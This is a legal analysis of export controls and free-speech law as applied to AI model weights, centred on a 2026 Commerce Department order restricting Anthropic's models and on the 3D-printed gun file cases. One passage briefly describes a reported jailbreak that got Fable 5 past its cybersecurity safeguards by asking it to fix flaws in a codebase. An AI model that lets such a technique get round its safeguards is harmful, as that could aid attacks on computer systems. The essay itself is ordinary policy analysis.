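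If the laboratory is in China, the company still ordinarily needs no licence to send it unlisted weights. It would need one if, for example, the laboratory belonged to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, or if the company knew that the laboratory would use the model for a biological weapon. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot escape liability by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a university department with a website and a plausible research plan may show no such signs. If the weights came under 2D352 or 1E001, the company would need a licence to send them to any laboratory in China.

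The weights are published if the company posts them on a public website under terms that let anyone share them. The German laboratory, the Chinese laboratory and the military academy can then all download them without the company needing a licence.

| How BIS classifies the weights | To Germany | To China | To a US citizen at home | On a public website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted (most likely) | No licence in ordinary cases | No licence in ordinary cases | No licence | Outside the EAR |
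| Software under 2D352 | No licence in ordinary cases | Licence | No licence | Outside the EAR |
| Technology for a listed pathogen, under 1E001 | Licence | Licence | No licence | Outside the EAR |

A US citizen in the United States does not need a licence because giving him the weights is not an export. The EAR apply when an item leaves the country or when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export". A listing could still affect American users, because a company would have to ask all its users for their location and nationality to find out which ones are foreign. But BIS could not require the company to ask an American why he wants the weights, or to refuse him if his answer is worrying.

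### The same weights under EU law

Suppose the German laboratory wants to pass the weights to a partner in China. US rules still apply to US-origin items abroad, so the laboratory would need a BIS licence if the US company would have needed one to send the weights to China directly. It would also have to comply with the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, under which national authorities license exports of listed items from the EU.

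The EU's list includes the Australia Group's entries, and one of these, for DNA synthesiser software, closely matches 2D352. Its technology controls use the same "required" test, so the arguments about weights and listed pathogens apply in Europe too. Most listed items can move between EU countries without a licence, and the regulation does not require a developer in one EU country to vet users in another. A general authorisation covers exports of most listed items to close partners such as Japan and the United States. As in the US, national authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for a biological weapon.

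The EU also excludes technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction, so software under an ordinary open licence can still qualify. But European authorities have applied the exclusion to unpublished work more narrowly than BIS has. The UK kept the EU's rules when it left, and HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), a guide for British universities, warns that an intention to publish does not put controlled research in the public domain. A scientist who sends such research abroad before publishing it may break the law.

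The Netherlands applied this view to a virus paper in 2012. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish the work in the US journal *Science*. The Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send the manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed the licence.

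Under the Dutch government's reasoning, an EU developer might need a licence before first posting weights "required" for a listed pathogen, because the weights would not yet be in the public domain. A European authority would then have one chance to stop publication, whereas BIS has none under section 734.7. The licence requirement would not cover a general genome model outside the list, or weights that someone has already posted elsewhere.

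### Adding biological models to the lists

In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the Commerce Department that the US should start talks with the Australia Group about export controls on AI models. It wanted the controls to cover only models whose abilities raise serious biosecurity concerns, and did not ask for them immediately. It also advised the government to consider whether similar models would be available from sources that the US and its allies cannot control, according to Export Compliance Daily.

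An entry with a computing threshold like that of 4E091 would miss most biological models. One based on what a model can do would require developers to test for dangerous abilities and governments to agree on the tests. The synthesiser software entry took effect 11 months after BIS proposed it, even though the Australia Group had a clear type of product to describe. Developers might release new models several times while the group's members negotiated.

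Listing a model would also affect companies that depend on foreign investors. As Duffy and colleagues explain, US investment rules treat items that BIS controls for CB reasons as "critical technologies". A foreign investor that wants a board seat at a company that develops them, or access to its private technical information, may have to notify the government first. For a start-up, that could be a stronger reason than the licence requirement to avoid developing a listed model. It could train a less capable model instead, or publish the weights, which would take them out of the EAR.

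## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict who could use AI models that a private company had already released. It acted through an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, rather than through the control list. Within hours, Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide. The models were general-purpose, and the government was worried about hacking rather than biology. But a biological AI model that people use over the internet would raise the same legal question of whether a company exports a model when a foreigner sends it a question and reads the answer.

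### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that asked AI developers to cooperate with the government and disclaimed any new power to compel them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model they were building qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

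Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold by statute, including the Commerce Department's power over exports under ECRA. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The scheme tests only for cyber abilities, so a genome model that could help someone design a virus but could not write an attack on a computer network would not qualify as a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was.

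### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic was already gating its most capable models. In April it had shared the first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky (Fortune, 2026). On 9 June it launched Mythos 5 and a public version, Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but also had safeguards that stopped it from answering certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology.

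Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send a model out of the United States, to move it between foreign countries or within one, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS replaced or withdrew the letter.

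The last of these is a deemed export, which the EAR treat as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its California office has, in law, exported them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but Anthropic's other employees did, so the letter applied to some of the people who had built the models.

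Anthropic could not tell on short notice which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, even though the letter did not require a licence to serve them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

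The two sides disagreed about the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

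David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a much more serious problem. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm Amazon's role.

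### How the controls ended

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department planned to send similar letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek to block it while the case went on. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had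 exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, the statute behind most US sanctions. Anthropic, which was in daily talks with the government, did not join the suit.

Those talks produced a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no such order, but it said it was limiting the release at the government's request.

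On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of the two models. The department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

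Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day, and Legion dropped its suit. The order had lasted 18 days, and no court had ruled on it. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of sudden disruption.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. An is-informed letter imposes a control on one company and takes effect at once. BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments. Kessler told the House committee that BIS also does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

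According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has fairly often sent these letters to US firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, requiring licences for sales to specific customers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic letter used the same procedure but named no customers, and it covered foreigners everywhere.

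Such a letter can cover an unlisted item, so the department did not need ECCN 4E091, the model-weights entry that BIS never enforced. It still needed a legal power that applied to the case, and it cited two.

### The two legal grounds

The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA's section on emerging and foundational technologies. It lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on such technologies if they are essential to national security. BIS had used the same section for the synthesiser software entry, but only after public comment and agreement in the Australia Group. The four House members said the section requires an interagency and public-notice process before the department identifies a technology for control. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. The department could answer that "interim" controls exist for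 cases too urgent for the full process, although that reading would let it avoid the process whenever it called a case urgent.

The second ground was 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the EAR. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence to export any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" or serve a "military-intelligence end use". The rule covers the intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them would be useful to such a service. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record.

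The order's scope is much harder to justify on this ground. The order turned a rule about the military intelligence of listed countries into a licence requirement for every foreign person, including Legion's Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown calls this use of the provision unprecedented. If the government argued that only a worldwide rule would keep out Chinese intelligence officers, because they do not register under their own names, the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on any useful product whose buyers can lie about who they are. It would also make the regulation's list of countries unnecessary.

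### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds give BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers, so neither allows it to require a licence for using a model over the internet if the user receives nothing that the law counts as an export.

As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users exchange text with the model without seeing its weights, design or source code. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a foreigner who could theoretically access technology has not received it, and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release. A release depends on whether the person learns the underlying technology.

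BIS had also said, in advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that a company is not exporting when it lets foreigners use software or computers remotely without sending them any technology or source code. Industry has relied on these opinions for years, and according to Mayer Brown they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. The letter did not explain why an AI model should be treated differently.

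An order limited to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights would have had a stronger legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, and a foreign engineer who can open the weights file has access to the technology itself. Such an order would not have affected ordinary users, but it might have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

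### The government's best arguments

The government never set out its reasoning in court, but three arguments were open to it.

A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, copied its models' abilities in this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, the government could argue that access to those answers amounts to a slow release of the technology.

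Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

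The comparison with reverse engineering is fair, though distillation may be easier and more rewarding. But the argument supports a much narrower order. Distillation takes large volumes of questions, which a host can count. The government could have required a licence for bulk use by foreign AI developers without affecting a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to tidy a contract.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another route, treating the model's answers as the controlled item. The EAR already control technology for many listed items. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer is itself technology, and the user has plainly received it. This avoids the question of whether giving a user access to the model releases it.

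According to Harvard Law Review, however, the letter did not take this route. It required a licence for the models without mentioning their answers or naming a controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Mayer Brown adds that the EAR's definition of technology uses "required" where the statute uses "necessary", so an answer would have to pass the same "peculiarly responsible" test as technology for a listed pathogen. Most answers from a general-purpose model would fail that test, including those about contracts and recipes, which have nothing to do with any listed item.

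To justify banning all access because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, so that only a general licence requirement would stop them. Rozenshtein treats this as a factual question that the two sides dispute. Anthropic conceded that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, but said that thousands of hours of testing had found none that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a ban, no developer could release a new model.

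Congress has let BIS decide for years what counts as an export, and it did not object when BIS extended the term to releases inside the United States. The government could also argue that covering remote access is a similar extension. A court might accept that BIS can change its interpretation, but BIS would probably have to explain why it was departing from three published opinions, and it gave no explanation in the letter.

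### What a court could have reviewed

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to set it aside as unreasonable or badly explained, and it requires agencies to publish most new rules in draft. ECRA's section on administrative procedure (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from the rulemaking requirements and from the ordinary right to judicial review.

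Vivian Dong, a lawyer at a non-profit legal group, discusses which claims can still go to court in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). The article is about a different dispute, over the government's demand for a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. According to Dong, a court can still stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers and breaks a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and can also hear claims that the agency violated the Constitution. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not point to a specific command that the agency had broken.

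This standard would have made Legion's case difficult. Showing that hosted access is a poor fit for the word "export" would not have been enough, because nothing in ECRA expressly forbids BIS to read the word that way. Legion might have done better to argue that BIS had not followed the process for identifying emerging technologies. If ECRA itself makes that process mandatory, the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not excuse BIS from following it. Legion could also have argued that the order unconstitutionally restricted speech, a claim that ECRA leaves open.

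Timing was a separate obstacle to a court ruling. Legion sued on the eleventh day of the order, and the order ended a week later. A court can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again, but a small company that has its service back has little reason to pay to continue the lawsuit. Anthropic had the largest stake and perhaps the best claim, but it needed the agency's permission and chose to negotiate.

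BIS's theory therefore went untested, and other developers now have to take it into account. At the House hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path.

### The remote-access rule and the bill behind it

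On 15 November 2026, five months after the letter, BIS claimed authority over another kind of remote use when it released the rule on advanced chips in data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

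The rule departs from BIS's old advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the earlier position that a "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. Under the new rule, a data centre outside the United States may need a licence because of who rents its computing power. This is because BIS treats an operator's switch from a permitted to a prohibited use of its chips as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if the chips don't move.

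The November rule only partially supports the Anthropic letter, because it starts from a physical product that is on the control list and that someone exported. Anthropic's weights were unlisted, and its users received neither weights nor hardware. But the rule suggests that at least part of the government believes ECRA extends to some remote services without a new statute.

One part of it resembles gated access. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot show who its customers are, BIS will presume that the chip exporter knows of a violation. An exporter that wants to keep selling must therefore make the data centre identify its customers and find out where they are headquartered. The duty does not cover what the customers compute, so a permitted customer could train a model on human viruses without anyone having to ask about it.

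The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to give BIS express power to regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which suggests that the agency once thought it needed new authority.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover hosted access. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has, and courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that never became law. If enacted, the bill would let BIS require a licence before a foreigner used a hosted model, but would give it no power over Americans. The dispute over the word "release" would then matter much less.

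### A letter about a biological model

Suppose the hypothetical company hosts its genome model and lets anyone register. A government laboratory tests the model and finds that it can suggest changes that would help an animal virus infect people. The Commerce Department wants to act within days, so it sends the company an is-informed letter.

The military-intelligence ground would suit this case poorly, because BIS would have to connect the model to the intelligence services of the listed countries. That connection was at least plausible for a hacking tool, since intelligence services break into computers, but someone designing pathogens might work for an army's medical institute or for no government at all. The emerging-technology ground would fit better, as the synthesiser software entry suggests, but it would again face the objection about skipped procedure.

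BIS's power over weapons of mass destruction fits biological AI models best. Just Security describes it as a power to inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing such weapons, including biological ones. It also avoids the mismatch over countries, because the EAR's rule on biological weapons concerns what the recipient will do with an item. BIS would not have to use a rule about Chinese espionage to restrict a Canadian programmer's access.

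BIS would still need evidence of a risk that someone will make a weapon. That evidence might be easy to find for a letter that named a few foreign laboratories with military ties, and such a letter would match BIS's practice with chips. A letter that covered every foreign user would include vaccine researchers in Germany and crop scientists in Kenya, and BIS would have to explain why their access created an unacceptable risk. It might say that it cannot tell a careful scientist from a dangerous one over the internet. That is an argument for vetting users, but under the EAR BIS could require vetting only for foreigners.

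The letter's legal strength would depend partly on how the company distributes the model. If the company sends copies of the weights to approved laboratories abroad, each shipment is an export in the ordinary sense, and a letter requiring a licence for each would have a firm legal basis. If it only hosts the model, it could raise the same objections about release that Anthropic might have raised. In either case, foreign scientists on its staff who handle the weights would need licences, which could stop work on the model at a small company with a few key researchers from abroad.

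Rozenshtein's argument about answers is stronger in biology than it was against Anthropic, because ECCN 1E001 already covers technology for named pathogens. If a model gave a foreign user a set of mutations that made a listed virus spread more easily, that answer might be "required" technology even though the model as a whole is not. The company would then need a licence for the answer even if it had received no letter. But it could comply without asking users who they were, by blocking such answers for foreign users or for everyone. The rule would encourage companies to screen requests, which is useful but easier to evade than checking users. A user can divide a project into harmless-looking questions, and many changes to a genome have effects that neither the company nor a filter can predict.

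A letter on any of these grounds, like a list entry, would not let BIS vet US citizens in the United States. Americans lost Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice. An order of this kind restricts domestic users less when the company knows who its users are. The developer of a specialised genome model might have a few thousand registered scientists, and it could ask each for proof of citizenship or permanent residence and restore access within days to those who provided it.

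The government might still get broader vetting by negotiation. Anthropic promised to report risks and malicious use in return for the end of the controls, and BIS could ask a biological developer to check all its users on similar terms. The developer's willingness would depend on how much money the controls were costing it. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and had just filed for a stock-market listing, so each day offline was expensive. A developer that sells mainly to American drug firms could exclude foreigners and promise nothing.

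Letters also apply only to the companies that receive them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place models with stated technical features in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list, so that every developer would know the rule. For biological models, BIS would find it as hard to define dangerous abilities for this category as for the main list.

The EAR's exclusion already gives developers an incentive to publish, and a letter would strengthen that incentive. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its weights private, but a non-profit developer that had always planned to release its model openly would have fewer.

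## Free speech: the 3D-printed gun files

A company that receives an is-informed letter could still post its weights online, because the EAR do not cover published material. The government could close this gap by requiring permission to publish. The company would probably argue that such a rule violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. No US court appears to have decided whether model weights count as speech. The closest dispute concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer.

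### Five years without a ruling

Defense Distributed began posting its files in late 2012, free to anyone in the world. The best known was for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told the organisation to take them down. The department's export rules for military items are stricter than the EAR and at the time also covered ordinary firearms and technical data about them. It argued that posting a file where foreigners can download it is an export.

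Defense Distributed removed the files and asked the department whether its rules covered them. Under the regulations, the department was supposed to decide within 45 days, but it took nearly two years and then refused to exempt most of the files. Meanwhile, copies stayed on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

The organisation sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused by two votes to one. Davis (2016), writing for the majority in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, compared the harm from each possible mistake. Wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive Defense Distributed of its rights for a time, while wrongly granting it would let new files spread to foreign websites and stay there "essentially forever". The majority took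 no position on whether the files were speech or whether the department had acted lawfully.

The majority also noted that Defense Distributed could legally share the files with US citizens alone. The government had argued that the organisation could have complied by verifying the citizenship of anyone who wanted the files, which in effect meant gated access that excluded foreigners. Judge Edith Jones, who dissented, called this idea ludicrous because people can easily give false personal details online.

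Five judges voted for the full court to rehear the case, too few to succeed (Blackman, 2017, *5th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Defense Distributed v. Department of State*). The Supreme Court also declined to hear it. By 2018 the government had kept the files off the organisation's website for five years, and no appeals court had decided whether it had the right to.

### From the State Department to the EAR

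In the summer of 2018, the State Department settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let it publish the files and to change the department's rules. Several states, including Washington, sued at once, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the rule change the day before the files were due to go back online. In 2019 he set the rule change aside because the department had not given Congress the legally required notice or properly explained its change of position.

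The government was already planning to move most ordinary firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, and a companion State Department rule made the change in January 2020. The EAR usually excludes published material, so anyone could then have freed a gun file from control by posting it. BIS prevented this by adding 15 CFR 734.7(c). The states sued again, and another Seattle judge blocked the move for gun files. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted that order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

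Under paragraph (c), as it stands in the eCFR, a gun file remains subject to the EAR after publication if it meets three conditions. It must be software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that certain entries on the control list already cover. It must be posted on the internet in an electronic format. It must also be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that makes the part. Posting such a file on an open website requires a licence because foreigners can download it.

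### Would the same wording work for weights?

BIS could write a similar paragraph for weights that someone posts in a form that ordinary software can load and run. It would first need to add biological models to its control list, because paragraph (c) only preserves controls that the list already imposes.

The words "ready for insertion" keep the gun rule narrow. An engineer can still publish drawings of a pistol, explain how it works or argue about its design, as long as she does not post a file that a printer can use directly. A rule on weights could similarly let a developer publish its paper, its code and a description of its training data. But a gun design can also be shared as a drawing for people to study, while a trained model exists only as weights, so a scientist who cannot share the weights cannot share the model at all.

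The two kinds of file also lead to harm in different ways. A printer that receives a gun file makes an object that is itself on the control list. A genome model produces a sequence, which someone must then judge, build and test in a laboratory. The model is further removed from the weapon than the gun file is, and its output is information. Both differences would help a developer in court.

Even if the wording worked, the rule would restrict only foreign access, like the rest of the EAR. Defense Distributed resumed publication in 2020 and now screens people who want its files. It refuses anyone outside the United States. Because of a state law, it also refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, but residents of most other states do not need one. A developer of a biological model could comply with a paragraph like 734.7(c) by turning away foreigners.

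### Prior restraint and content

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids a communication before it takes place. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

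A system that requires permission to speak can be constitutional if the law gives officials clear standards for refusing permission. If permission depends on what the speaker wants to say, the system must also meet the conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: officials may hold up speech only briefly, a court must rule promptly, and the government must go to court and justify the refusal. In Jones's view, the State Department's system met none of these requirements. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it "advisable", Defense Distributed had waited two years for an answer, and Congress had ruled out ordinary judicial review.

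Courts also review a rule more strictly if it is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its subject or message. The government must prove that such a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that they serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than necessary.

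Jones thought the department's rule was content-based because it restricted design files for guns but not for jewellery or kitchen supplies. The Ninth Circuit had held in *United States v. Mak* (2012) that the arms-export rules were content-neutral because they defined technical data by function. Jones replied that the Supreme Court had since said, in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), that a rule defining speech by its function or purpose can be content-based. In 2022, after her dissent, the Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* that such rules are not always content-based, which gives the government more room to defend a rule based on what a file can do.

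### When computer code counts as speech

These protections apply only if what is restricted counts as speech. Around 2000, three appeals courts considered whether computer code does. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged the requirement to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit held that his source code, the version people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used such code to state hypotheses exactly and review one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

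In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It called for intermediate scrutiny because the code also has a practical function, and sent the case back to the lower court.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer communicates with another, but held that instructions to a computer are never protected. It upheld the federal law against distributing such programs because the law restricted them for what they did, not what they communicated. Of the three cases, *Corley* helps the government most, because the court let it forbid publication of a file outright.

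In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. In November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey a digital file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is registered or licensed as a manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued, and in February 2026 it lost in the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

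Krause (2026), writing for all three judges in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code". Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause compared code to navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products, like compasses. Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were or how people used them, and it had declined an invitation to add those facts.

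The decision partly helps both supporters and critics of regulation. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, titled its article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). That title overstates the ruling, because the judges did not decide whether the gun files were speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code if they can show that it is expressive.

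In a second case, in September 2026, a federal judge in Delaware upheld a similar ban on distributing gun files. CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional* reports that the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence that the code was expressive. The judge also struck down the state's ban on printing a gun at home as a violation of the Second Amendment.

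Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", meaning without extra proof that it is expressive. New Jersey first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the state filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and the Court had not decided whether to take the case as of early December.

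### Are weights speech?

The government's simplest argument is that nobody reads weights. A scientist who opened the hypothetical company's file would learn nothing from the numbers in it. Software multiplies the numbers with an input to produce an output, so sharing weights resembles giving instructions to a machine, which *Corley* leaves unprotected. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that computers run, but the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code in that case. The Third Circuit's ruling, issued after their paper, better supports their conclusion.

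A developer could answer that weights are a scientific result. Scientists also need software to interpret raw telescope data, but few people would say the data therefore communicate nothing. Researchers do study weights. The team behind Evo 2 found patterns inside the model that correspond to biological features, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Other scientists need the weights to check such findings, and this checking resembles the peer review that persuaded the court in *Bernstein*.

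Under Krause's test, the result would depend on the developer. Defense Distributed offered little beyond a general claim that its files had scientific, artistic and political value. A non-profit institute could describe the paper it published with its model, the scientists who examined the weights and the questions they answered. A company that posted weights only so that drug firms could run them would have a weaker case. The same law might therefore be valid as applied to the company but not to the institute, even if their models were equally dangerous.

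If weights count as speech, a rule limited to biological models may be content-based, because it would restrict a genome model but not a weather model of the same size. The government would do better to define the covered models by a tested ability, such as proposing changes that help a virus spread between people, and to argue that the rule regulates function. But a gun file can cause harm without teaching anyone anything, while a genome model is dangerous mainly because of what its user learns from it, so restricting the model looks more like restricting content.

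In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that forbade giving designated terrorist groups several kinds of help, including training in specialised skills. The Court treated the law as a restriction on content, because whether people could speak to the groups depended on what they said. It still upheld the law because it covered only help given directly to those groups or in coordination with them, and left independent speech alone. By analogy, the government could more easily justify a rule against sending model weights to a laboratory it has identified as dangerous than one against posting them publicly.

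Preventing a pandemic would surely count as a compelling interest. The government would find it harder to prove its rule was narrowly tailored, especially if people could already download a similar model elsewhere. It would need evidence that the restricted weights give a malicious user significantly more help than published sequences and existing tools do. Jones criticised the State Department for invoking national security without such evidence.

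### A ban, a licence and a duty to vet

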